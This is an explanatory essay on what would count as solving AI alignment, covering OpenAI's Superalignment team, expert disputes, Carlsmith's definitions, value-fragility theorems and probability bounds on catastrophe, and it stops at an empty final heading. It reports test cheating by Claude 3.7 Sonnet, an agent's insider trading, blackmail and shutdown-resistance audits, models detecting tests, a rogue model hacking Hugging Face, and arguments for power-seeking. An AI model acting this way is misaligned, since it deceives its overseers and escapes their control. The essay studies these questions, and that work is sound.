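# What would count as solving the AI alignment problem

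## The alignment problem and why "solved" needs a definition

AI alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend, without seeking power they did not intend it to have. Engineers spell out what ordinary software should do, but developers of large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, cannot do this because the models learn their behaviour from data. In pretraining, a model learns to predict a vast body of human text. Developers then use reinforcement learning to make high-scoring outputs more likely, but the score is only a proxy for what people want. Singh explains in *What is superalignment and why are AI researchers raising concerns?* that an aligned system follows what people mean by an instruction, not just its literal wording.

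Most of the worry is about superintelligence, which is AI far better than any human expert at nearly every cognitive task. Nobody has built it yet. CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* traces the idea to the 1960s, when the British mathematician I.J. Good wrote about an "ultraintelligent machine". Superintelligence matters for alignment because people now keep AI systems in line largely by looking at their work. A programmer can read a model's code, and a researcher can read its written reasoning. That check weakens once the work is too advanced for people to understand, and researchers have no proven replacement.

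Loss of control means that AI systems acting against human intentions end up holding most power, and humans cannot reverse it. This includes human extinction, as well as a world in which people survive but decide nothing. It does not include a dictator with an obedient superintelligence, since a person is still in charge, though few would call that a good result. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project, wrote in a September 2026 post quoted by CBS News that companies that managed to control superintelligence would have created "the most intense concentration of power in human history".

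### Wrong aims and honest mistakes

An AI system can do harm by pursuing the wrong aim or by making a mistake while pursuing the right one. An assistant that misreads a request and deletes the wrong file has made a mistake. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's tendency to cheat on the test cases for its code looks more like a wrong aim. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, the AI company that made the model, describes this behaviour in *Alignment is not solved* (2026). As a system gets more capable, it usually makes fewer honest mistakes, but a wrong aim becomes more dangerous and the system gets better at hiding it. Having an "aim" in this sense doesn't require feelings or desires, only that the system keeps working towards some result and changes its methods when blocked.

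It can be hard to tell from an AI system's behaviour which of the two has happened. In one test by the evaluation group Apollo Research, a trading agent that ran on ChatGPT learned of a merger before the market did. One trader warned it about insider trading, another told it that everyone was counting on it, and it bought 2,000 shares. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a researcher formerly at the safety organisations FAR.AI and Redwood Research, argues in *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* that the agent had no bad aim of its own and reasonably inferred that its users wanted the trade and wanted to be able to deny it. He also cites a finding that strong standing instructions raised the rate of misconduct to nearly 100% when they encouraged it and cut it to nearly 0% when they discouraged it. He may be right about the agent's aims, but an agent that breaks the law unless somebody firmly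 forbids it is not very reassuring either way. A record of what the agent did doesn't settle what it intended, so anyone who defines success by what AI systems intend will need some other kind of evidence as well.

MIRI's *The Problem* sets out the usual argument for why a capable system would seek power that nobody meant it to have. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is one of the most pessimistic groups in the field. Its research leadership puts the chance of human extinction above 90% unless governments step in soon.) A system that can finish long and difficult tasks has to persist when its plans fail, as the chess program Stockfish does when an opponent blocks its attack. For nearly any goal, being shut down or having humans change the goal is an obstacle, while money, computing power and influence are useful. A persistent and capable enough system therefore has reason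 to resist shutdown and gather resources, even though no developer put survival or ambition into it. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, says the training most likely to produce such a system is heavy reinforcement learning on long real-world tasks, such as running a business for profit, where acquiring resources is part of doing well. In early 2024 he gave this route a 20–25% chance of proving catastrophic. Nearly two years later he still considered it the most worrying one, but thought developers had not yet done enough of that training for the problem to show itself, which means the argument has barely been tested.

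### A deadline without a test

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced a new team, co-led by its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and by Leike, who worked there at the time. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the goal was to "solve the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment in four years", and the company would dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to the problem. The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, then run it at great scale and use it to work out how to align something much smarter. To check the first researcher, the team would search for bad behaviour and suspicious internal workings. It would also deliberately train some misaligned models to test whether its methods detected them.

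In an interview a few weeks later, published as *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (Filan, 2023), Leike explained the "core technical challenges" as the general technical measures for aligning a superintelligence with a set of human values. This restates the problem without saying what would count as solving it. He also gave milestones. After two years the team should have a good idea of which techniques would work on the automated researcher, and after three it should be mostly done building it. But the team could meet every milestone on time without anyone knowing whether the result was safe. Leike wanted far more confidence than a batch of tests could give, perhaps with some formal verification (a mathematical proof that a system has a certain property), but he said he did not know what this would look like and did not think anyone did.

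According to a footnote in OpenAI's announcement, solving the problem includes producing evidence and arguments that convince the machine learning and safety community. This criterion stops a company from being the only judge of its own work. Leike told Filan that he wanted independent assessment for that reason, since people so easily convince themselves of things they have an incentive to believe. But the footnote leaves open who belongs to the community, how many members have to agree, what evidence they should ask for, and how much danger may remain when they agree. In the same interview, Leike described a field without much consensus even on what good alignment research is. Such a community might argue for years over a real solution or agree on a false one.

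In May 2024, ten months after the announcement, Sutskever and Leike left and OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people before anyone had applied the footnote. Goldman (2024), citing Bloomberg, reported that the company would fold the team into its broader research. Within days, Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, citing half a dozen anonymous sources, that the team never received anything close to the promised share and that OpenAI's leadership routinely turned down its requests for extra capacity. OpenAI did not respond to his request for comment. Leike wrote publicly that his team had at times been "struggling for compute". One source told Kahn that the team never learned whether the promise meant 20% in each of the four years or 5% a year for four years.

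According to the sources, the team lacked computing power and, after Sutskever fell out with the rest of the leadership, had no one with the standing to obtain it. OpenAI could just as easily have withheld computing power from a team with a perfect definition of "solved", so it would be too simple to blame the missing definition. But the programme gave outsiders no way to judge how much of the problem it had solved, either at ten months or at the end of its four years, in July 2027.

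Leike told Filan that he worried most about people not knowing how aligned a system was, more than about the system being misaligned. He thought nobody would release a system that everyone agreed was unsafe. He feared a case in which a company has a very capable system that is probably fine, a few experts are still worried, and releasing it would earn something like a billion dollars a week. The company waits a week while the experts run more tests, but the tests are inconclusive, and the experts ask for another week, then another. Leike's remedy was to get very good at measuring alignment. That would help, but it would not end the standoff unless somebody had said beforehand which result was good enough.

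### Whether it is solved already

By early 2026 some researchers were saying that the alignment problem was mostly solved, and Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* collects several examples. Garriga-Alonso quit his safety job in December, seeing "no point" in more speculative alignment work. In January David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress in alignment research.

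They are optimistic for two reasons. In the 2010s, researchers expected powerful AI to learn by trial and error in simulated worlds, as game-playing programs did, and could not see how it would learn human values. Language models instead learn from human writing, so they absorb a good deal about what people value before anyone tries to teach them. Progress has also come in steps, which lets developers make mistakes and correct them. Garriga-Alonso gives this second reason the most weight, arguing that no single new model will jump so far ahead that developers cannot repair a failure.

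Anthropic also measures how its models behave. An auditing model puts the model being tested in awkward situations, such as an impending shutdown that it can prevent only by harming people, and a separate model judges what it does. Leike reports that Anthropic's models improved a great deal on this measure between May and November 2025. In tests of whether an AI agent would act against the people it works for, for example by blackmailing them, bad behaviour fell to essentially zero with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and stayed there. He calls the audit very imperfect, and it is a company's test of its own products. Models can also sometimes tell that they are being tested and change their behaviour, although Anthropic's best guess was that this explained only a small part of the improvement.

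Leike argues that alignment is solvable but, as his essay's title states, not yet solved. In his view, developers don't need to align a superintelligence themselves. They need a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it. He argues that they will be able to check this model because they can still follow its work. This is the 2023 plan with better models to carry it out. He writes that aligning superintelligence itself remains an unsolved problem, and that the field has so far worked "on easy mode" because humans can still understand what the models produce.

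Hubinger, who works at the same company with the same models, is much more worried. He too considers current models fairly well aligned, but he argues that the evidence comes from faults that are easy to detect. Developers can fix a fault that a person can see in a transcript, and every misaligned model they have caught so far either wrote out its bad reasoning in plain words or misbehaved in an invented scenario. He borrows a scale of difficulty from Chris Olah, a colleague at Anthropic, which runs from trivial through the steam engine and the Apollo programme to the unsolved mathematical problem P versus NP. If alignment only requires training away faults that people can detect, he places it at the easy end and expects it to be manageable. But he does not think anyone has yet seen much evidence against it being as hard as the Apollo programme.

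Garriga-Alonso grants that current systems are too weak to take over, but replies that they are also too weak to hide a plot in their written reasoning, and nobody has found one there. He asks why they would suddenly start plotting. Hubinger answers that training favours whatever performs well, and that as models improve, the characters that perform well will include some that conceal their aims competently. Audits and transcripts of today's models cannot settle this disagreement, because both sides predict that today's models will look fine. MIRI goes further than Hubinger and holds that many of the problems will not appear until a system is so powerful that its first failure would leave no chance to try again.

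Much of the disagreement, however, is about words. A writer who goes by plex argues in *Product Alignment is not Superintelligence Alignment* (2026) that "alignment" now means both making a product like Claude friendly and knowing how to build a superintelligence safely, so progress on the first is mistaken for progress on the second. People also disagree about how much danger can remain once the problem is solved. Dalrymple's 5–8% is a great relief to someone who used to expect 40–50%, but Transformer points out that a one-in-twenty chance of extinction could still make AI the largest threat humanity faces. Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist, believes that safe AI is possible. But he has said that companies would have to make their systems millions of times safer to match the risk people accept from nuclear reactors, and that they will not do so without regulation. Yann LeCun,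 formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, thinks that the risk of an AI takeover is overblown and that centralised control of AI is the bigger threat, according to TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026).

Events since then have weakened the optimists' case. CBS News reports that in the summer of 2026 an AI model OpenAI was testing went rogue and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The hack was not a bid for world power, so Garriga-Alonso's observation about plots may well still hold, but his broader claim that models just keep getting better at following what developers intend looks weaker. Singh quotes Hubinger, who wrote in September that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one, and who put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Singh also quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist,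 who wrote at about the same time that he believed no lab had sufficiently solved alignment and monitoring.

Anyone who proposes to hold back superintelligence until alignment is solved has to define "solved": which systems and disasters the claim covers, how small the remaining probability of catastrophe must be, and what evidence would show it. They also have to ask whether delay is enough, which became a practical question in 2026, when developers paused some of their own training. The answer depends on whether the danger shrinks during the wait, and that takes more than time. The Superalignment team, for example, nominally had four years, but according to its members it could not get the computers it needed.

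## Deciding what a solution has to cover

In the footnote to its 2023 announcement, OpenAI said whom a solution had to convince, but not what it had to achieve. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) tries to define what it has to achieve in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* He starts from two goals, Safety and Benefits. Safety means avoiding loss of control. Benefits means getting access to the main good things superintelligence could do for people, such as curing diseases and ending poverty. He thinks the core of the problem is that pursuing Benefits can lead to failure on Safety.

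Carlsmith calls an AI system rogue when it seeks power in a way that neither its user nor its designer intended, for instance by resisting shutdown, lying about its abilities or escaping from the computers it is supposed to run on. Loss of control is the extreme case, and it can happen without the systems conspiring. Many could go rogue separately, for different reasons, and keep fighting and trading with one another while humans lose everything. Humans came to dominate other species in much the same way, without any one group planning it.

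This definition is deliberately narrow. If a doomsday cult builds an AI system to destroy the world and the system does it, nobody has lost control in Carlsmith's sense, because the system did what its makers wanted. Nor has anyone lost control if people freely hand over companies, courts and armies to AI systems that never go rogue. He grants that this could turn out badly, but thinks it is a different problem.

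Benefits is just as easy to misread, because it only requires access. A dictator who could use a superintelligence to cure cancer but uses it to watch his subjects instead still satisfies it. The word "main" leaves room for some loss. In his 2024 draft, *What is it to solve the alignment problem? (Notes)*, Carlsmith accepts safe systems that run 10% slower than unsafe ones, while in the finished essay he calls a thousandfold slowdown a very serious drawback. He cares most about getting help with the arrival of advanced AI itself. He wants a superintelligence that can make the next generation of systems safe, or tell people that it can't.

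Carlsmith counts the problem as solved only if, besides achieving both goals, somebody has built superintelligent agents, meaning systems that make and carry out long-term plans, and people can safely elicit the agents' main abilities. Eliciting an ability means getting the performance a system would give if it tried its hardest to do the task the way people want. Carlsmith says that humanity has avoided the problem if nobody builds such agents, and has handled it if somebody builds them and keeps control but can't safely elicit their main abilities. He calls any outcome with both Safety and Benefits a victory, and any with Safety alone a costly non-failure.

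| Outcome | Superintelligent agents | Main benefits | A world of this kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding, as a costly non-failure | No | No | The present one |
| Avoiding, as a victory | No | Yes | Huge numbers of fast AI agents, each only somewhat smarter than a person, cure the diseases |
| Handling, as a costly non-failure | Yes | No | A superintelligence sits in a sealed box and nobody dares to use it |
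| Handling, as a victory | Yes | Yes | A superintelligence does nothing but mathematics, while weaker systems do the medicine |
| Solving (always a victory) | Yes | Yes | Assistants like today's Claude, but vastly more capable, work for people who still make the big decisions |

Carlsmith would accept a costly non-failure if the alternative were loss of control. He focuses on solving the problem because he thinks someone may well build superintelligent agents quite soon, even if it would have been wiser not to. Avoiding the problem, for example by delay, also works only as long as nobody builds such agents.

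The definition leaves out two conditions that many readers would expect. First, it doesn't require the system to have good motives. Developers who held a hostile superintelligence captive and still got reliable work out of it would have solved the problem, although hardly anyone would call that system aligned. Second, it doesn't require people to know that the system has the right properties. Carlsmith writes in his notes that, strictly speaking, no verification is necessary. That is reasonable for a philosopher describing a state of affairs, but a government deciding whether to lift a ban can't use the definition as it stands, because a lucky gamble would count as a solution just as much as a well-founded judgement.

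Carlsmith's definition also covers only part of what people mean by "alignment". *The problem with the word alignment*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that talk of a single "Alignment Problem" conflates at least six problems, including preventing takeover, making the reasoning of AI systems intelligible, and keeping these systems from eroding human agency. Carlsmith's definition covers takeover and much of task performance, but a world where people had gradually stopped making their own decisions could still meet it.

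### Stricter standards

In his notes, Carlsmith rejects a much looser standard, associated with MIRI's founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, which a system could meet with just under a 50% chance of killing everyone. Most of the pressure is toward a stricter standard, though, and his essay discusses five that are more demanding than his.

Safety at all scales would require developers to get safely from the first superintelligence to the most powerful AI anyone could ever build. People who ask for a "scalable" solution sometimes mean this, and it ought to appeal to anyone who expects the first superintelligence to design a far stronger one almost at once. Carlsmith thinks that humans can't plan for such systems now and should get help from the first superintelligence instead. It might try its best and still find no safe way to go further, but humans working alone wouldn't have found one either. This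 argument only works if the first superintelligence is honest and wants its successors to be safe and open to correction. Carlsmith accepts that his definition requires this, which makes it much more demanding than it first appears.

Someone who expects an unregulated race might ask for fully competitive safety, so that a careful developer could keep up with a reckless one at every level of capability. The alignment tax, the extra time and money that safety requires, would then have to be close to zero. Carlsmith thinks the tax only has to be low enough that nobody loses control, given the competitors who actually exist. He adds that most reckless developers don't want to lose control of their systems either, so better evidence about the danger, or a free copy of the safe method, might change what they do.

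Permanent safety would rule out loss of control forever. Carlsmith admits that requiring this fits ordinary language, because it sounds strange to say that somebody solved a problem and then failed at it later. He still doesn't require it of a solution, because he thinks that trying to secure the whole future in advance would be controlling it too tightly. He would rather put future people in a position to get superintelligent help with their own share of the work.

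Near-term safety is a much more modest standard, which requires only that nobody loses control for some limited period, such as the first few decades after the first superintelligence. A government about to lift a ban would surely want at least this much, and researchers who talk about "ending the acute risk period" have something like it in mind. Carlsmith doesn't include even this in his definition of a solution. He wants to keep the definition technical, and people ordinarily distinguish aligning a superintelligence from doing something with it. He is also scared of some of the ways to stabilise the world, such as a great deal of top-down control.

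Carlsmith accepts that this implies one developer can solve the alignment problem and loss of control can still come soon afterwards. Suppose a careful company has a safe and useful superintelligence in March, but a rival's system escaped control in February and is already running on stolen computers around the world. The careful company has solved the problem because rogue systems don't yet hold most of the power, but the rogue system still takes over in June. Carlsmith mentions two other ways this could happen. The successful company may have too little power compared with its reckless rivals, or its methods may be too slow to keep up with an ongoing race.

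This fits poorly with his argument that Safety already includes having methods competitive enough to prevent loss of control. If Safety only has to hold until the day of the solution, it only guarantees competitive methods until then. The gap does little harm in a series of essays about technical methods, since readers can keep the remaining conditions in mind. But it matters a great deal in a rule about when people may build superintelligence, and whoever writes such a rule will have to add near-term safety back and say how many years it covers.

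### Whether values have to match exactly

Complete alignment is the most ambitious of the five. It would require a superintelligence to share fully the values that people would endorse if they could reflect without limit, or at least to aim at whatever such reflection would produce. The best-known version is Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition". The case for it assumes a superintelligence that has long-term goals, pursues them as hard as it can, escapes every restraint and refuses correction. Its goals would need to be exactly right, because even a small mistake could leave a future worth nothing by human standards. Yudkowsky called this the fragility of value. Carlsmith notes that people who believe value is fragile usually prefer to begin with a system that accepts correction rather than aim for complete alignment first.

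Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) turn the idea into theorems in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*. In their model, humans assign a value f(x) to every state x of the world, and a trained agent assigns a value g(x). The researchers training the agent can't make g identical to f, but they can guarantee that g passes some test of closeness to f before they release the agent. The agent then pushes the world towards states where g is high, with a power k that grows without limit. In one simple version, the probability that the world ends up in state x is proportional to p(x)e^(k·g(x)), where p(x) is the probability before the agent acts. As k grows, nearly all of the probability moves to the states where g is highest. People can't correct the agent or switch it off after its release. The agent's values count as catastrophic if the expected human value always falls to the lowest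 possible level, whatever the starting point and whatever method of optimisation the agent uses.

Suppose the world has N possible states and the test allows g to differ from f in at most a share β of them. Cross and colleagues prove that, if humans regard no state as perfect, an agent with catastrophic values can pass whenever β is at least 1/N, which is enough to allow a single error. Their example is a railway junction with two trains and two switches. Humans give 0.9 to the setting that sends both trains straight on, 0.7 and 0.4 to the settings where one train turns, and 0 to the setting where both turn and crash. An agent can agree with them about the first three settings, give the crash a value of 1, and cause the crash once it is powerful enough. Twenty two-way switches have about a million settings, so a test that excluded such an agent would have to allow fewer than one error in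 a million. Humans who regard several states as perfect are somewhat safer, because a catastrophic agent then has to be wrong about all of those as well as the worst state.

In a world that varies continuously, no test of this kind is strict enough to rule out a catastrophic agent. The test can require f and g to lie within any tolerance of each other across any share of sampled states short of all of them. An agent can still pass with values that nearly match those of humans, apart from a spike that makes the worst state its favourite, because the spike can always be thin enough. Teaching the agent everything that people care about doesn't help either. Cross and colleagues imagine a restaurant agent that, like its owners, values both the number of meals it serves and the satisfaction of its customers, but trades one against the other at a different rate. It may serve as many meals as it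 can and give up on satisfaction altogether.

These theorems show that catastrophic values can pass the tests, but not that training is likely to produce them. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the spiked function as not particularly natural. Nobody knows how probable each set of values is after training, so the danger can't yet be estimated. Their result also depends on unlimited optimisation. Carlsmith disagrees with the whole tradition on this point, because he thinks developers can restrict what a superintelligence can do, give it rules such as "don't lie" that hold whatever its long-term goals are, and keep the power to correct it or shut it down. Cross and colleagues are closer to him than the title of their paper suggests, since they recommend designs that limit optimisation, such as the quantilizer, which chooses from the top few per cent of available actions rather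 than always taking the best one. Their work is therefore a better argument against unlimited optimisation than for complete alignment. It also casts doubt on certifying a superintelligence by testing alone, because in the model a catastrophic agent can pass even a test that covers every state of the world.

Another reply, in Carlsmith's notes, is that people get along without knowing one another's ultimate values. Someone rescuing Bob's grandmother from a fire doesn't need to work out what Bob would think if he were vastly more intelligent, only that Bob, as he is, would not want her killed on the way out. Most of the disasters people fear from AI would violate people's wishes at least as flagrantly. For harder cases, he suggests an "honest oracle", an AI system that truthfully answers questions such as whether people would immediately regret a plan if they knew all about it. People could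 consult it before allowing another system to act. He concedes that an honest oracle could be extremely difficult to build, and his suggestion does shift much of the difficulty to making the oracle honest. Still, honesty is a smaller target than everything humanity would value after endless reflection.

### The danger from obedient systems

Michael Nielsen of the Astera Institute thinks that all of this concerns the wrong danger. His *ASI existential risk* (2025) argues that the fundamental threat is the power that artificial superintelligence (ASI) confers, whether humans or rogue machines wield it. He imagines a member of a doomsday cult asking a superintelligence for a virus that spreads like measles and kills like Ebola. An aligned system might refuse, but the biologist Kevin Esvelt found that he could retrain an openly available model for a few hundred dollars to be far more helpful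 with pandemic agents. Nielsen also doubts that armies will accept systems that withhold dangerous truths from them. Such a cultist is plausible, since police who raided the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo found enough sarin to kill more than four million people, according to the historian Charles Townshend.

The example is based on a question Nielsen takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom about whether there is some cheap, easily made technology that could end humanity. Nobody knows of such a "recipe for ruin". If one exists, people might take centuries to find it or never find it, but a superintelligence could find it quickly and explain it to anybody who asked.

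In a postscript from June 2025, Nielsen says that his critics confuse solving the alignment problem with making superintelligence safe for humanity. He compares alignment to arm strength in an Olympic swimmer, who needs it but will eventually swim worse by training nothing else. He thinks alignment research may even add to the danger. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, is an alignment technique, and it made ChatGPT polite enough to become one of the most rapidly adopted consumer products in history. That success helped start the race towards superintelligence. Nielsen believes that many alignment researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic have made human extinction, or something about as bad, more likely, though he desperately hopes he is wrong.

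Nielsen and Carlsmith agree almost entirely on the definition. Carlsmith deliberately excludes misuse from Safety and says repeatedly that a solution in his sense is not enough. But they disagree about what happens next. Carlsmith hopes that people will use safe superintelligent help to improve governance and deal with reckless rivals. Nielsen doubts that the companies racing to build superintelligence will also create the institutions to restrain it, or that they will stay uncorrupted by so much power. He would rather people built up governance and defences outside the companies, though he admits that he can't see a complete path from there to safety.

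His charge that alignment research speeds up the race relies heavily on the history of one technique. It would also be much weaker if governments banned superintelligence until researchers had solved alignment, because the research could no longer speed up a race to build it. But such a rule would make his main worry worse. The ban would end the day researchers solved alignment, and the cultist would benefit along with everyone else. Whoever writes the rule has to decide whether a billion deaths from a virus that a human ordered would count as a failure.

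### Whether the problem ever ends

In *Why “Solving Alignment” Is Likely a Category Mistake*, Nate Sharpe objects to the word "solving". He compares the search for a solution to expecting a single paper on how to achieve permanent marital bliss, and adds that parents don't solve their children and no country has solved international relations. He thinks the best anyone can hope for is to keep negotiating and correcting, because people, AI systems and the world they share will all keep changing.

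He also asks whom a system should be aligned to. Individual users may want harmful things, shareholders want profit, majorities have oppressed minorities, and developers are a small, unrepresentative group. Philosophers have not agreed on an objective morality, and if an AI system claimed to have discovered one, people would need to trust the system before they could believe it.

One reader commented on the essay that a machine generally good at managing, maintaining and negotiating would itself be the solution. That is a fair answer to the marriage comparison, but it leaves open whose interests the machine would negotiate for. A better reply is that success can have a time limit. Engineers can say whether a flood barrier is likely to hold for the next thirty years, even though nobody will ever solve flooding. Sharpe's objection is a serious problem for requiring permanent safety or complete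 alignment, but Carlsmith had already given up both.

The question of whom to align to is harder to dismiss. Carlsmith counts a system as rogue only if neither its user nor its designer intended what it did, so a system that helps its user deceive its designer is not rogue. Intentions can also be unclear. He imagines a company whose rules for its AI system accidentally imply that it should lie about its own safety to anyone it believes is a terrorist. If the system does so, it is hard to say whether the company intended the lie. Carlsmith answers that the cases that matter most are clearer. If the rules happened to imply that the system should kill everyone, the people who wrote them would have rejected that after a moment's thought. He is probably right about the worst disasters, but this doesn't settle what an AI system should do when its user and its designer want different things.

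The online essay *alignment is infinite* goes further than Sharpe and says that the big alignment problem is literally infinite. But it also says that if building smarter-than-human AI really is a terrible idea, humanity could come to understand this, ban it, and greatly reduce the yearly risk of losing everything that matters. On that view, people can be fairly safe without ever finishing the alignment problem.

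### Surviving without a solution

*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne) describes four ways for humanity to survive AI, only one of which involves alignment. In a technical plateau, the science turns out to be too hard for anyone to build extremely powerful AI. In a cultural plateau, humanity bans the research. In the alignment story, people build extremely powerful systems whose goals keep them from destroying humanity. In the oversight story, some systems do have destructive goals, but people can reliably detect and disable them. Both plateaus are what Carlsmith calls avoiding the problem. In his terms, oversight would count as handling the problem, or as solving it if people could also get the systems to do their most useful work.

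The alignment story requires only that an AI system have no reason to destroy humanity, not that it love or obey humanity. Such a system might care only about obscure mathematics, or fly off into space and leave people alone. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that this would last, because developers have no use for a system that flies away and would build another that they could exploit.

Cappelen and colleagues find problems with the other stories too. So much talent and money is going into AI that a technical plateau looks doubtful. A ban would need the agreement of rivals who each stand to gain by continuing to develop AI, and it would have to hold for a very long time, because the question is whether humanity survives the next few thousand years. Oversight would have to be close to perfect over that period, since even a small chance of failure adds up.

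Cappelen and colleagues estimate the danger by multiplying the probabilities that each story fails, given that the ones before it have failed. If every story has a 50% chance of saving humanity, the probability of destruction is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 6.25%. Somebody who puts the most faith in alignment might give the technical plateau a 10% chance, the ban 20%, alignment 50% and oversight 40%, which makes the probability of destruction 21.6%. If alignment were certain to fail and the other three numbers stayed the same, that probability would double to 43.2%, though humanity would still be more likely than not to survive. All of these inputs are illustrative. Cappelen and colleagues conclude only that a person needs a lot of confidence in particular stories to get the probability of destruction below about 5%.

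One story can also make another less likely. Cappelen and colleagues imagine that in 2030 a safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city. Because the city survives, nobody is alarmed enough to ban further research, and in 2040 a stronger system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. They don't conclude that people should let accidents happen, and they admit that nobody knows how often an accident would lead to a ban. But the example supports Nielsen's suspicion that partial success at safety can make the larger problem worse.

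Cappelen and colleagues also define a bad outcome differently from Carlsmith. They count extinction, a drastic and lasting fall in population, and a world in which people can no longer make meaningful choices about their own lives. They don't count AI systems taking political control, as long as people keep a good deal of freedom in their private lives. If AI systems seized every government on Earth and then left people to live happily under their rule, Cappelen and colleagues would say that humanity had survived, while Carlsmith would call it a loss of control.

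## Writing the criterion as a bound on the probability of catastrophe

Suppose a company announces that its new system has less than a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. The claim could be true on Cappelen and colleagues' definition of a bad outcome and false on Carlsmith's. It also doesn't specify who made the estimate, whether it covers the next year or the next century, whether it includes stolen copies of the system, or whether it assumes the system stays in a laboratory.

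Besides a number, a risk bound has to state which event it is about, which systems and actors it covers, for how long, under what conditions of use, and whose estimate it is. A complete one might read: "An independent panel estimates a probability below 1% that this system will kill a billion people within ten years of its release, whether its developer runs it under the agreed restrictions or a thief runs it without them." Nobody has published a bound this specific for superintelligence, but several proposals include some of these parts.

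### A bar set at even odds

Yudkowsky's bar, which Carlsmith rejects as too loose, comes from *AGI Ruin* (2022). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can handle roughly the whole range of tasks people can. Yudkowsky writes that he would accept a powerful AGI that completes some "pivotal" task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. A pivotal task is one big enough to stop everyone else from building an AI system that destroys the world. His stock example is burning all the world's GPUs, the chips that AI runs on. He doesn't recommend it, but uses it to show roughly how much power the task would take. Without the pivotal task requirement, a harmless sponge would meet the bar, even though building one wouldn't stop a rival company from destroying the world six months later.

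He sets the bar so low because he believes that humanity, on its current course, will almost certainly build an AGI that kills everyone. He thinks almost all the difficulty lies in getting any real chance of survivors, and that a team that managed it could probably get the risk under 5% with only slightly more effort. Since he expects the first failure of a dangerous enough system to leave no survivors, he thinks people have to get the important things right on what he calls the "first critical try". He uses 50% to mark where he thinks the hard part ends, not as a level of risk he is comfortable with.

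Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, turned the bar into a definition of "safe" in *What does it mean for an AGI to be 'safe'?* (So8res, 2022). His definition leaves out proof and certainty because he doubts that anyone will be able to prove much about these systems. To explain why 50% is nearly good enough, he compares a safe AGI to a probabilistic circuit, a computing device that gives the right answer only some of the time. Once engineers have a circuit that is right 51% of the time, they can usually improve it a great deal. For example, they can run it 10,000 times and take the majority answer, which will be right nearly 98% of the time.

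The majority vote works because the runs are independent and a wrong answer does no harm, and neither is true of launching a superintelligence. Soares only says that the two cases are a bit alike, and he may well be right that a team that understood its system well enough to reach 50% would know how to go further. But a team could also arrive at 50% because it had no idea whether its system was safe. Yudkowsky partly guards against this by asking for "justifiable cause to believe" that the system won't kill everyone, and any bound needs a condition like this.

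Yudkowsky and Soares can write a bound for one system, without covering other developers or later years, because a successful pivotal task would leave no rivals. One reader of Soares's post objected to the whole plan, arguing that safety is an ongoing process with many layers, such as monitoring and careful deployment, rather than a matter of building one system that doesn't destroy the world. On that view, a bound has to cover many systems over a long time, and a 50% risk from each would be far too high.

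### A definition in symbols

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2020), in *On the Ethics of Building AI in a Responsible Manner*, wrote a version that doesn't depend on any particular task. They describe the future as a sequence of states of the world, s̄. An "alignment verifier", Rₐ, looks at a whole sequence and returns 1 if it is in line with human interests and 0 if it is catastrophic. A probability distribution P over sequences is δ-aligned if

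P[Rₐ(s̄) = 1] ≥ 1 − δ,

so δ (delta) is the largest probability of catastrophe that the definition allows. With δ = 0.01, at most one future in a hundred may be catastrophic.

The other term, ε (epsilon), concerns training. Developers train a system to maximise a reward, and it learns a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions. Training rarely finds the best policy, so the definition covers every policy whose expected reward is within ε of the maximum. The reward is (ε, δ)-aligned if all of those policies lead to δ-aligned futures. Raising ε makes the standard stricter because more policies have to be safe, whereas raising δ loosens it.

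Their example is a fleet of self-driving cars whose reward is highest when they avoid accidents, drive smoothly and keep to the legal speed. One day all the cars stop. The passengers get out, and the cars lock their doors and drive off empty down the motorway at exactly the speed limit. The policy earns nearly the maximum reward, but any human judge would give it a 0. A developer couldn't defend this reward by pointing to another fleet that had learned to carry passengers, since the definition covers every near-best policy.

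According to Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, earlier writing on alignment implicitly set both ε and δ to zero, which allows no risk. Yudkowsky protested two years later that he had never asked for absolute certainty. Whoever is right, a real technology could meet the criterion if δ is above zero.

The definition is less helpful in specifying the event, because the verifier, Rₐ, has to cover everything people care about. If developers could write Rₐ as a computer program, they could subtract an enormous penalty from the reward whenever it returned 0. A human judge can replace the program, but may not notice what is wrong. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues imagine a chatbot that is rewarded for making people happy. It finds that less intelligent people are happier, so it gradually makes its users stupider, and people could take a generation to notice the change.

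They also find the definition too broad. If the self-driving cars worked exactly as intended but professional drivers lost their jobs and social unrest followed, the verifier would return a 0, although the same could happen with any labour-saving machine. They propose judging a system by what happens in a simulator and classing harm that appears only in the real world as a "butterfly effect" or malicious use, neither of which they regard as an AI problem. This makes the theory of alignment cleaner, but it would be a poor rule for a government because it would leave out Nielsen's cultist with his virus and anything else the simulator failed to model.

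### The Compton constant

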